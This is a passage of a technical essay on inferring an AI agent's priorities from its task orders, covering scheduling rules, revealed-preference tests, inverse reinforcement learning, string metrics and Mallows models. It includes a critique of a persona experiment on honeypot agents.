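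Smith's rule also assumes that a task takes the same time wherever it falls in the order. Lenstra and Shmoys exclude set-up times that depend on the previous job, because including them would make the problem as hard as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. But agents often have such set-up times. An agent that has just read a large codebase to fix one bug can fix another bug there more quickly, so it might do the two together even if neither is urgent.

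The agent may also be minimising something other than total waiting. If it wants to minimise how late its most overdue task is, the best order is by due date, a rule that Lenstra and Shmoys trace to J. R. Jackson in 1955. This order doesn't depend on importance or duration, so nobody could infer either from it.

### Which task the agent would give up

An agent that is going to finish its whole list gets the value of every task, whatever order it chooses:

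overall value = (sum of the values of all the tasks) − (total cost of waiting)

The first term is the same for every order, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The report could be worth 1,000 to the agent and the email 1, or the other way round, and the agent would choose the same order as long as the loss from delaying each task didn't change.

People often do a less important task first because it is more urgent. Someone might pay a parking fine before phoning a friend because the fine goes up tomorrow, even though she would phone the friend if she could do only one and there were no penalty for skipping the other. Similarly, an agent might write an email before a report because somebody is waiting for the email, but immediately drop the email if it could do only one.

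For someone worried that an agent's preferences may conflict with a user's, what the agent would sacrifice usually matters more than what it would do first.

### What the agent believes

An agent acts on its beliefs, so an unusual belief can look like an unusual priority. Suppose an agent fixes a bug first because the bug could leak customer data. It might put the chance of a leak at 50% and the harm at 20, or the chance at 1% and the harm at 1,000. The expected harm is 10 in both cases, so the bug comes first either way. Yamin and colleagues point out that the same choice fits different losses under different probabilities, so they ask models for their beliefs separately.

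Beliefs about duration have a similar effect. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a research project summary, reports that when durations are uncertain and several machines share the work, sorting by importance divided by expected duration is nearly optimal. An agent following this rule would use its own estimates of duration, and language models' estimates can be several times too long. If it overestimates every task fivefold, the order doesn't change, because all the ratios shrink by the same factor. Uneven errors can change the order. If the agent thinks the email will take an hour instead of six minutes, but is right about the report, the email's ratio falls from 10 to 1, below the report's ratio of 2. The report now comes first, although the agent's priorities haven't changed.

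The agent may also believe that a task is likely to fail. If one failure ends the whole job, starting with checks that take little effort and are likely to fail reduces wasted work. Lenstra and Shmoys mention this as the least-cost fault detection problem, which a sorting rule like Smith's also solves. An agent that follows such a rule may begin with a trivial check simply because it expects the check to fail.

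### Tests that a single order always passes

Economists can study preferences without estimating any weights by asking whether a set of choices is consistent with any stable preferences. Suppose a shopper buys four bags of coffee and one of tea when coffee costs $2 and tea $1, then buys one bag of coffee and four of tea when the prices are reversed. She spends $9 each time, when she could have bought the other basket for $6. If more is better, her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other, which is a contradiction.

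The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out this kind of contradiction, including across longer chains of choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a shopper's choices satisfy GARP, there is a utility function under which every purchase was the best she could afford. Hal Varian set out practical testing procedures in 1982. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that the theory must assume more is better. Without that assumption, any set of purchases could have come from someone who is indifferent between all baskets, so no data could count against the theory.

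Tasks have no prices, but Marcel Richter gave a condition in 1966 that applies to choices from any set. In effect, if an agent picks the report when it could have picked the bug, and the bug when it could have picked the email, it must not reject the report in favour of the email.

Any single task order is consistent with some fixed ranking of the tasks. Suppose an agent does the report, the bug, the email and then the files. Each pick places a task above those still on the list, and finished tasks leave the list, so no later pick can reverse an earlier ranking. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would fit this order even if the agent had drawn the tasks from a hat.

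Repeating the same list doesn't help much. If the order varies, we can reject a single strict ranking, but not a general random utility model, which allows the agent's preferences to differ from run to run. If one order turns up in 30% of runs, we can suppose that the agent had that ranking in 30% of runs. The Plackett–Luce model makes narrower predictions, so we may be able to reject it using repeated runs of one list.

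#### The power of a test

A test is informative only if an agent without stable preferences would probably fail it. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power as the chance that random choices violate the axiom being tested. One order over one list has a power of zero. If we instead offer an agent all three pairs from a set of three tasks, two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles, so the power is 25%. The power rises to 62.5% with all six pairs from four tasks, and to 88% with all ten pairs from five.

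Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated the power of two experiments with people. In one, participants divided money between themselves and someone else. Random choices violated GARP 75% of the time, compared with 9% for the participants. In the other, which involved gambles, the figures were 91% and 44%. Participants in both experiments were therefore much more consistent than random choices, though the 44% violation rate would look very high without that comparison.

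Researchers often tolerate small violations by using Afriat's efficiency index, which is 1 if the choices are consistent and falls as the shopper wastes more of her budget. This makes the test easier to pass. In the experiment on sharing money, 75% of random choices violated GARP, but only 59% scored below 0.95.

Random choice can also be too easy a comparison. Andreoni and colleagues show that a test may be unlikely to detect inconsistency if its budgets cross far from the options people choose. The equivalent for an agent would be a set of task pairs in which one task is always obviously more urgent. Picking at random would produce cycles, but an agent that noticed only the obvious urgency would pass the test without revealing anything about how it makes closer decisions.

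Most tests treat choices as rational until a violation turns up. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) instead starts from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly and requires evidence against it. This seems like the better default for AI agents, because a weak test can easily make an agent look coherent.

Language models have done well on some of these tests. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency above 0.997 in each of four domains, higher than people in comparable experiments. But the study offered only two goods at a time and used relatively few budgets. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) checked the power of its tests by simulating 100 random agents, each making 25 decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that results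 in this area vary with the prompt, model, version and domain.

Passing even a powerful test wouldn't show what the agent wants. Andrews notes that many utility functions can fit the same choices, and that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible goals. The theorems also cover choices under uncertainty, but there they test beliefs and preferences together, so a model passes if at least one combination of the two fits its choices.

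### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists study a similar problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which gives a number for each step. An algorithm then finds a policy, a rule for how to act in every situation, that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with the policy and try to work out the reward function.

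Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000, and immediately recognised that it has many solutions. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell worked out which rewards remain possible if the agent acts optimally and its reward depends only on the situation it is in (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Later work covers more general rewards and agents that make mistakes.

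One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing the total. Suppose we add 5 to an agent's reward for finishing the report and subtract 5 from its reward for whichever task it finishes last. Without discounting, each order's total reward is unchanged, so the agent behaves the same way. But someone looking at the new reward function would think that the agent cared more about the report. Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity remains even if the agent's choices are noisy and the analyst knows its choice probabilities in every situation.

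A second source of ambiguity is that behaviour depends on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose the user reads half of an agent's reports and the rest are archived unread. An agent that gets 10 for a report the user reads and 0 for one the user doesn't has an average reward of 5, and so does an agent with the opposite rewards. The two will behave identically until the user starts reading every report, when the first agent's average reward for writing rises to 10 and the second's falls to 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, because of this, a reward learned in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different consequences. Their result requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, not just on the action itself.

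These ambiguities matter when we want to predict what an agent would do with new options or less supervision. If we only want to predict the order in which it will do similar tasks in the same setting, any reward that fits the observed order will give the same answer.

#### Agents that may be irrational

The results so far assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into actions. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

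Suppose an agent does the report, the bug, the email and then the files. It may want to do them in that order and plan well. It may want the opposite order and have a planner that always picks the worst option. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that produces this order whatever the reward is. All three explanations fit the order perfectly. Each can also account for everything else the agent does, so watching it on more tasks would not show which one is right.

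Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. An agent with a fixed routine and no wants takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account must also specify the agent's wants and biases. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the original explanation and the reversed one are about equally simple.

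One reply is that the length of a program depends on the computer language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some contrived languages, but argue that it holds in reasonable ones. A more practical reply is that we can rule out the mirror image by assuming that agents don't systematically choose what they least want. People routinely judge when others are being irrational, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions about how agents choose can solve the problem, but argue that they cannot come from behaviour alone.

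Assumptions developed for people may not suit AI agents. But an analyst can examine an AI agent in ways that are impossible with a person. For example, the analyst might find that the program around the model takes tasks from a fixed queue, in which case the agent is following a routine.

Even a reasonable model of how an agent plans can mislead an analyst if it is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate cite work from 2020 showing that mistakes about which options an agent had can sometimes be catastrophic for inferring its reward. An analyst could easily make this mistake with task orders, for example by thinking that an agent passed over an email that it couldn't have answered yet.

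### Patience

The values of tasks do affect the order if the agent discounts the future, meaning that it values a reward less the longer it has to wait. Suppose it values finishing the report at 70 and fixing the bug at 10, and the report takes five hours and the bug one. Each hour of waiting multiplies a task's value by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, the two tasks are together worth 76.0 if the agent does the report first and 75.8 if it does the bug first, so it starts with the report. With a factor of 0.8, the totals are 25.6 and 26.4, so it starts with the bug.

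An observer who sees the agent fix the bug first can't tell whether the agent is impatient or cares more about the bug. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that valued the fix at 20 would also do it first.

Economists encountered the same problem with dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to study decisions with later consequences, such as when to replace a machine. Without further restrictions, choices do not identify the discount factor in these models, a result that *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) attributes to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible value. Without such restrictions, data on choices and situations also cannot refute the model.

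Most of this theory uses a constant discount factor, but an agent might discount differently, for example by giving the next hour extra weight and all later hours about the same weight. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses which rewards remain possible for such agents. An analyst who assumes the wrong form of discounting could mistake an effect of the agent's discounting for a difference in what it values.

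### Variation that restores identification

An analyst can often recover the missing information by changing the tasks instead of collecting more runs of the same list, though what they learn depends on what they change.

Varying the durations can separate importance from length. The analyst can tell the agent how long each task will take and lengthen the email from 0.1 hours in small steps. If the agent follows Smith's rule and moves the email behind the report once the email takes more than 0.5 hours, the two tasks have equal ratios of importance to duration at 0.5 hours. The report must then be 5/0.5 = 10 times as important as the email, a far more precise estimate than the original upper bound of 50. Under Smith's rule, doubling every duration should leave the order unchanged, which the analyst can also check.

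The same idea works with noisy agents and lets the analyst compare them. The analyst adds the logarithm of duration to a rank-ordered logit, then divides the other coefficients by the absolute value of the log-duration coefficient, which removes the noise scale. Suppose that, at equal durations, the report's estimated value exceeds the email's by 4.6 for agent A and by 2.3 for agent B. If the log-duration coefficients are −2 for A and −1 for B, the scaled gap is 2.3 for both. Since exp(2.3) is about 10, both agents treat the report as about ten times as important as the email. This comparison assumes that both agents follow a noisy version of Smith's rule and believe the durations they were told.

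Offering the agent random subsets of tasks can show whether it has a consistent ranking, because its choices can then contradict each other. The analyst can also check whether dropping the email changes the odds of choosing the report over the bug, which it shouldn't under Luce's axiom. But random subsets alone can't distinguish importance from duration, because an agent that always does the shortest task first will be consistent across every subset.

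To learn which tasks an agent would give up, the analyst has to make it give some up. For example, the analyst could give the agent four one-hour tasks and only two hours, and tell it clearly that it cannot return to the rest. If the agent understood the limit, the two tasks it completes show what it would keep. The analyst can learn more by making the report take two hours and leaving the others at one. If the agent uses both hours on the report, it values the report more than any two of the other tasks together, assuming that their values add up. The analyst should repeat the time limit at every step, because the timed negotiators did so badly when they heard it only once.

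Time can take the place of money in a GARP test. Andrews suggests dividing time between tasks as one setting for testing language models. An agent might split eight hours between writing documentation and fixing bugs, while the analyst varies how many pages or fixes it gets per hour. These rates act as prices, so the agent's choices can contradict each other.

To control for the agent's beliefs, the analyst can state the relevant facts and vary them at random. Suppose a bug could leak data, and the stated chance of a leak rises from 1% to 50%. If the bug's position in the agent's order stays the same across many task lists, the risk of a leak is probably not why the agent fixes it early. The agent may also have ignored the stated chance, so it helps to ask for its own estimate.

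Measuring an agent's patience, or discount factor, requires a change that affects the future without making any current task more or less appealing. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. For example, the analyst could tell some agents that tomorrow will be much busier and see whether they change what they do today. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that, contrary to common intuition, this does not generally give a single discount factor, but it does narrow it to a finite set of values. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, instead assume something about the shape of the rewards, such as that more is always better or that each extra unit adds less than the one before. These assumptions can also identify the discount factor, sometimes even when the rewards remain uncertain.

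Combining several of these changes is better than making only one. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out some rewards that the other allows. They recommend using several environments because most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single one. For instance, an analyst could distinguish the two report-writing agents above by comparing their task orders when someone reads every report with their orders when nobody does. But no set of environments can expose Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image agent, which always does the opposite of what it wants, so the analyst has to assume that the agent being studied isn't like that.

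## String metrics and an experiment that relied on them

Ranking models need an assumption about how the agent chooses. Researchers can avoid this assumption by using a string metric, which measures how much two sequences of symbols, or strings, differ. Here, the sequences are the user's list and the agent's completed order. Newsham and Prince used several string metrics to test whether a described personality changes the order in which a language model does its tasks. Their experiment produced more than 16,000 complete task orders, so it is a good case for examining what these metrics can reveal about priorities.

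### Ways to compare two orders

Suppose a user lists a report, a bug, an email and some files. The agent does the email first, then the other three in the order listed.

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of single items that turns one sequence into the other. Here it is 2, because we can delete the email from third place and insert it at the front. Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician, introduced the measure in 1965 while working on error-correcting codes. It is the best known of the edit distances, some of which allow other operations or weight them differently.

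The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. In the example it is 3, since only the files stay where they were. For such sequences, the Levenshtein distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because replacing every mismatched item is always one way to turn one sequence into the other.

Three other measures count the items the two sequences share, so a higher number means the sequences are more alike. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of items that appear in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Here it has three items, the report, the bug and the files. The longest common substring allows no gaps, so it contains only the report and the bug. The longest common prefix is the series of items that both sequences share from the start. Its length is zero here because the agent began with the email.

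The Kendall distance counts the pairs of items that appear in opposite order in the two sequences. The email has moved ahead of the report and the bug, so the distance is 2 out of a possible 6.

These measures can give very different results for the same two orders. If an agent moves the last of 15 tasks to the front and otherwise follows the list, every task changes position, so the Hamming distance is at its maximum of 15. Yet the Levenshtein distance is only 2, and only 14 of the 105 pairs have changed order. Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model*, repeat an example in which the first and last of five items trade places. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Cayley distance, which counts the swaps needed to get from one order to the other, is 0.25, while the Kendall distance is 0.7. The two orders are close if the items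 are positions on a genome, but far apart if they are someone's preferences, because the favourite has become the least favourite. For preferences, Sørensen and colleagues recommend the Kendall distance or one of two measures based on how far each item's rank has moved, and they expect the Hamming distance to work badly.

### Equal distances from opposite orders

Even a well-chosen distance from the user's list does not show which tasks the agent favoured. Suppose the list has two work tasks and two personal ones, in the order W1, P1, P2, W2. One agent does all the work first, in the order W1, W2, P1, P2, and another does it last, in the order P1, P2, W1, W2. Both orders are two swaps of neighbouring tasks away from the list, so a distance that counts those swaps gives both agents the same score.

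| Measure, compared with the list W1 P1 P2 W2 | Work first: W1 W2 P1 P2 | Work last: P1 P2 W1 W2 |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 2 | 2 |
| Hamming distance | 3 | 3 |
| Longest common subsequence | 3 | 3 |
| Longest common substring | 2 | 2 |
| Longest common prefix | 1 | 0 |
| Kendall distance | 2 | 2 |

The first agent moved W2 forward past two personal tasks, and the second moved W1 back past the same two. Both changes are the same size. The metrics depend only on whether the items in the two sequences match, so they don't reflect that W2 is a work task.

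The common prefix does differ, but only because this list starts with a work task. If the list were P1, W1, W2, P2, the agent that did personal tasks first would have the longer prefix. The prefix therefore measures how long the agent followed the list before departing from it.

Reducing a whole order to one number inevitably loses some information. Four tasks, for example, have 24 possible orders but only seven possible Kendall distances from the list. The lost information includes the direction of the agent's priorities.

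We could keep it by instead counting the pairs of one work task and one personal task in which the work task comes first. The list scores two out of four, the work-first order four and the work-last order zero. This is as easy to calculate as a string metric, but the analyst has to decide beforehand which kinds of task to compare.

### The personality experiment

Newsham and Prince wanted to build decoy computers for cyber defence. An attacker who breaks into one should see what looks like a person at work, and different decoys should behave like different people. The researchers therefore needed a way to give an agent a personality and check that the personality affected what the agent did.

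Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2025) had already studied how a model plans a day. In *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents*, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a list of possible activities and asked for a schedule. Early trials showed a strong correlation between an activity's place in the list and its place in the schedule, so they shuffled the list for each schedule. The model still tended to follow the list order, with correlations for individual activities ranging from 0.30 for lunch to 0.82 for exercise. The correlations were lower but still present when the researchers also added a system message.

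In the later experiment, described above, models worked through 500 invented workdays one task at a time. A language model generated the schedules, which varied in their activities, durations, order and starting time.

The personalities came from the five-factor model, which describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each of the ten personas was high or low on one trait. The prompt began with a sentence such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public." A control condition left the sentence out. The researchers ran every condition on the same 500 schedules with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all since superseded by newer models.

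They analysed the orders in two ways. The first was to calculate each task's movement delta, which is its position in the completed order minus its position in the list. A task that moves from eighth to third has a delta of −5, which they read as the agent prioritising it.

For GPT-4o, the average deltas fitted the personas well. The high-conscientiousness persona brought work tasks forward, while the low-conscientiousness persona favoured personal time, reading and social media. The high-extraversion persona brought team collaboration, meetings and calls forward. The low-extraversion persona pushed social tasks back and favoured reflective time, personal time and reading. GPT-3.5 Turbo's deltas for the general "work" task changed little between personas.

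The second analysis used string metrics to compare each completed order with its to-do list. Newsham and Prince said that they did not know beforehand which metric would be most useful, so they tried several. They reported five, each scaled from 0 to 1: the common substring, the common prefix, the Levenshtein distance, the Hamming distance and a similarity ratio derived from the longest common subsequence. These are some of the averages they printed for GPT-4o:

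| Condition | Common substring | Common prefix | Levenshtein | Similarity ratio, as printed | Hamming, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| High extraversion | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Low extraversion | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| High conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Low conscientiousness | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

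The two extraversion rows differ by at most 0.02 on every metric, although the movement deltas show that one persona moved social tasks earlier and the other moved them later. The problem in the four-task example therefore also occurs in real data. Someone with only the string metrics would conclude that high and low extraversion have practically the same effect.

### Two columns that appear to be swapped

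The last two columns cannot be right as labelled. The Levenshtein distance cannot exceed the Hamming distance for sequences of equal length, and the completed order always has as many tasks as the list. This holds for every schedule, so it must also hold for the averages. But the low conscientiousness condition has an average Levenshtein distance of 0.89 and an average Hamming distance of 0.32. The same contradiction appears in eight of GPT-4o's eleven conditions.

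The similarity ratio has a related problem. If 93% of the tasks had kept their relative order, we could move each of the others into place with one deletion and one insertion, so the Levenshtein distance could be at most 0.14.

Swapping the two labels removes both contradictions. The Hamming distance for low conscientiousness becomes 0.93, which is above 0.89 as it should be, and the other ten conditions also satisfy the rule. The control condition also makes more sense, because an agent that follows the list closely should have a high similarity ratio and a low Hamming distance, and after the swap these are 0.85 and 0.35.

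The swap would also explain an odd result elsewhere in the study. Newsham and Prince ran the control condition at temperatures from 0 to 1.6 to see whether more randomness made the models depart further from the list. For GPT-4o, the common prefix fell from 0.60 to 0.42 and the Levenshtein distance rose from 0.20 to 0.32, as expected, but the column labelled Hamming distance fell from 0.87 to 0.81. They suggested that some tasks might land in their original positions by chance at high temperatures. If the column is really the similarity ratio, it should fall as the order departs further from the list, so that explanation isn't needed.

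The error doesn't affect the significance tests, which cover both columns, but it would mislead anyone who reused the Hamming figures. The rest of this section uses the corrected labels.

### Why every persona was statistically significant

For each model, Newsham and Prince compared ten personas with the control on five metrics, for a total of 50 comparisons. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming the two groups are equally spread out. In 50 tests at the usual 5% level, two or three would be significant by chance even if the personas had no effect. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and required a p-value of 0.001 or less.

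All 50 comparisons were significant for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 41 were for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Personality may have affected priorities, but the results for the two newer models also fit a simpler explanation, that the personas made them follow the task list less closely. Without a persona, GPT-4o did the first 53% of the tasks in order, on average, before departing from the list. None of the ten personas had a common prefix above 33%. Any sentence that made the model follow the list less closely would have shifted all five metrics, even if it didn't change the model's priorities. Newsham and Prince note that the results may be due to how different the control was.

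A persona sentence might well have this effect just by giving the model something other than the list to go on. A second control, such as "Imagine you are a person who lives in a small town," could have tested this. If that sentence also made GPT-4o depart from the list, most of the significant results would have little to do with personality.

The large number of schedules also made statistical significance easy to reach. With 500 schedules in each condition and scores that vary about as much as those of the extraversion personas, a difference of roughly 0.02 in average Levenshtein distance is enough to be significant. Several of GPT-3.5 Turbo's significant differences were not much larger than this, and the researchers acknowledge that its differences were far smaller than those of the other two models.

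Similar string distances can have different causes. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Levenshtein distance was 0.78 in the control condition, which had no persona, and GPT-4o's was 0.79 with high extraversion. GPT-4o showed a clear preference for social tasks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never followed the list much. Random shuffling would give similar distances too. A shuffle leaves one task in its original place on average, however long the list is, so the average Hamming distance for 15 tasks would be 14/15, or 0.93. GPT-4o had the same Hamming distance with low conscientiousness, a persona with which it consistently favoured leisure over work.

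A small distance is just as hard to interpret, because a persona whose priorities already match the list has no reason to change it. Newsham and Prince conclude that agreeableness and neuroticism had weaker effects than the other traits, possibly because the models are less receptive to them or because the tasks gave them few chances to show, but a match with the list could also produce small distances. It could also be why agents with high conscientiousness departed from the list less than those with low conscientiousness. In the earlier study, the schedules made from shuffled lists put the general work task at an average position of 3.3 and reading at about 10. If the later schedules were similar, an agent that wanted to work first could mostly follow them, while one that wanted to avoid work had to rearrange the whole day.

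### What the movement deltas show

Movement deltas show whether tasks moved earlier or later, which string metrics do not. In the four-task example, the work tasks have an average delta of −1 when work comes first and +1 when it comes last.

Deltas have their own problem, because a task's delta depends on where it starts. The first task on a list cannot move earlier and the last cannot move later. If an agent shuffled n tasks at random, a task that started in position i would have an average delta of (n + 1)/2 − i. On a list of 15, that is +7 for the first task and −7 for the last. An agent that ignored the list's order would therefore appear to avoid whatever the user put at the top.

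This could matter a lot if work tasks tend to come early in the schedules. Any persona that made the model follow the list less would then push work later on average, even if the persona didn't dislike work. The low-conscientiousness result is in that direction, so part of it may come from the layout of the lists. The high-conscientiousness result is in the opposite direction, which makes it more convincing.

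Comparing two personas with each other avoids the problem. Both worked through the same 500 schedules, so the starting positions cancel:

average delta for persona A − average delta for persona B = average final position under A − average final position under B

If meetings finish earlier under high extraversion than under low extraversion, the layout of the lists cannot be the reason. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the persona sentence changed GPT-4o's priorities and not just how closely it followed the list. However, Newsham and Prince ran their significance tests on the string metrics, and judged the deltas by whether the results matched what psychologists expect of each trait.

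A delta also measures only relative movement. The deltas within any schedule add up to zero, so bringing three meetings forward pushes something else back. Exercise might have a positive delta because the agent avoids it, or because the agent is keen on meetings.

### Where string metrics work well

String metrics don't require a theory of how the agent chooses, and a computer can calculate one for a list of this length almost instantly. They also work on a single run, which would give a ranking model far too little data. They suit questions about how closely an agent followed a plan. The temperature test was a good use of them because it was meant only to show whether randomness made the models depart further from the list.

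Researchers often use agent benchmarks to answer this kind of question. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) had models plan parts of a trip by calling tools, each with a price. Some tools did one step and others combined several, so many sequences could reach the same result. The researchers computed the cheapest sequence with a standard shortest-path algorithm, broke ties in favour of fewer calls, and told the models about this tie-breaking rule. They measured the Levenshtein distance between the model's sequence and the cheapest one, divided by the length of the longer sequence. GPT-5's average distance was 3% on five-step tasks and 19% on eight-step tasks. A simple rule that always chose the tool with the lowest cost per step averaged 75% and 85%.

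Here the reference sequence is the right answer, so the distance from it measures how far the model's calls were from what the user asked for, but not how much a mistake added to the cost. In one example from Qian and colleagues, the model's three calls cost 84.33 and the two calls in the reference sequence cost 83.40, a difference of about 1%. The sequences had no calls in common, so the normalised distance was 100%. The benchmark therefore reports the difference in cost separately.

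In *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) adapted the Levenshtein distance to compare plans for household robots with 40 plans written by people. They also used a measure that counts the actions found in only one of the two plans and ignores their order. Using both helps distinguish a model that chooses the wrong actions from one that puts the right actions in the wrong order. For an agent that finishes its whole list, the second measure is always zero, so any difference comes from order.

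*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) compares language models' plans with those of conventional planning software, and counts moving a step as one edit instead of a deletion and an insertion. By this measure, both orders in the four-task example are one edit from the list. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) treats each plan as a graph of steps and compares plans by the edits needed to turn one graph into another. If such a graph records only which steps depend on which, swapping two independent steps doesn't change it.

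This matters because many jobs have more than one good order. Suppose the only constraint on four tasks is that the report must come before the email. Twelve of the 24 orders are then valid, but a benchmark with one reference order would penalise eleven of them. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for this, saying they mostly rely on a single reference path. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) cites evidence that matching against a fixed sequence is too rigid and often marks down valid alternatives. Counting broken constraints would be fairer when several orders are valid.

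String metrics can also help us infer priorities if we measure the distance from the orders that different priorities would produce, such as work first, shortest first or earliest deadline first, as well as from the user's list. In the four-task example, the Kendall distance from the work-first order W1, W2, P1, P2 is 0 for the first agent and 4 for the second. This distance reflects the direction of the reordering because the reference order represents a particular priority.

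### The Mallows model

A distance becomes a full probability model if we assume that orders are less likely the further they are from some central order. The statistician Colin Mallows proposed this in 1957. In the notation that Meilă (2025), in *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models*, uses, the probability of an order is

P(order) = θ^d / Z

where d is its Kendall distance from the central order, θ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each pair of tasks in the "wrong" order multiplies the probability by θ. If θ is close to 0, the agent nearly always produces the central order, and if it is 1, all orders are equally likely.

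For four tasks and a θ of 0.5, Z is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 × 1.875, or about 4.92. The central order has a probability of 1/4.92, or 20%. The reverse order swaps all six pairs, so its probability is 0.5⁶/4.92, or 0.3%.

This model also describes an agent choosing one task at a time. At each step the agent starts at the top of the remaining central order and may skip some tasks before picking one. Each skip multiplies the probability of that pick by θ. With a θ of 0.5, the agent picks the first of four tasks with probability 8/15, the second with 4/15, the third with 2/15 and the fourth with 1/15. If the central order is the user's list, the model naturally describes an agent that mostly works down the list but sometimes skips ahead. A generalised version has a separate θ for each step, so the agent can follow the list closely at first and then more loosely.

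A Plackett–Luce model with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 gives the same first-choice probabilities as the Mallows model. The two models differ once the agent skips a higher-ranked task. Suppose the central order is report, bug, email, files, and the agent does the email first. Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of choosing the bug over the files next stay at 4 to 1. Under the Mallows model they fall to 2 to 1, because the files are now one place behind the bug instead of two. The Mallows model therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives from one step to the next. Which model fits better depends on whether the agent responds to the tasks themselves or to their places in the remaining list.

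Sørensen and colleagues point out that the Mallows model needs fewer parameters than models with a value for each item. It has one central order and one number for the spread, whereas Plackett–Luce needs 14 free weights for 15 tasks. But the Mallows model cannot represent an agent that strongly favours one task and is nearly indifferent among the others. Finding the best central order can also be very slow, though Meilă notes that it can become manageable when the recorded orders largely agree.

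If we fixed the central order to the user's list, the Mallows model would have the same flaw as the string metrics. The work-first and work-last orders are both at a Kendall distance of 2 from it, so the model would make them equally likely for any θ. The model becomes informative about priorities when we estimate the central order from the agent's behaviour. Sørensen and colleagues similarly treat the results of 68 Formula 1 races as noisy versions of one underlying ranking of 16 drivers. Their method also accepts incomplete rankings, which would help with agents whose lists contain different tasks.

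For the personality experiment, each persona could have its own central order of activity types. Calls and meetings should come near the front for a persona high in extraversion, and reading for one low in it. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), which applies ranking models to language model training, lets both the central order and the spread depend on context, which here could be the persona. If an analyst doesn't know which distance to use, *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) gives a method for learning it from the data along with the central order and the spread.

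### Fitting the same data with a rank-ordered logit

The experiment's logs record what was available at every step and what the model picked, which is the information a rank-ordered logit needs. A simple version for the extraversion personas would be

log(weight) = a × (1 if the task is social, otherwise 0) + b × (1 if it is at the top of the remaining list, otherwise 0) + c × duration

with separate values of a, b and c for each persona and for the control. Here b measures how closely the model follows the list, and a measures how much it favours social tasks. The string metrics combine these two effects in one number.

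Suppose b is 3 in the control condition. With ten otherwise equal tasks left, the top one has about 20 times the weight of each of the others, so the model picks it 69% of the time. If a persona lowers b to 0.5, that falls to 15%. The published results suggest that b would be high for GPT-4o's control and much lower for both extraversion personas, while a would be positive for high extraversion and negative for low extraversion. The useful test is whether a differs between the two personas, because a persona that only made the model follow the list less would change b but not a.

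In the small example, suppose a work task has three times the weight of a personal task and list position has no effect. The work-first order W1, W2, P1, P2 then has a probability of 3/8 × 3/5 × 1/2, or 11%, while the work-last order P1, P2, W1, W2 has a probability of 1/8 × 1/7 × 1/2, or 0.9%. Each of the string metrics (Levenshtein, Hamming and Kendall) gave both orders the same distance from the list.

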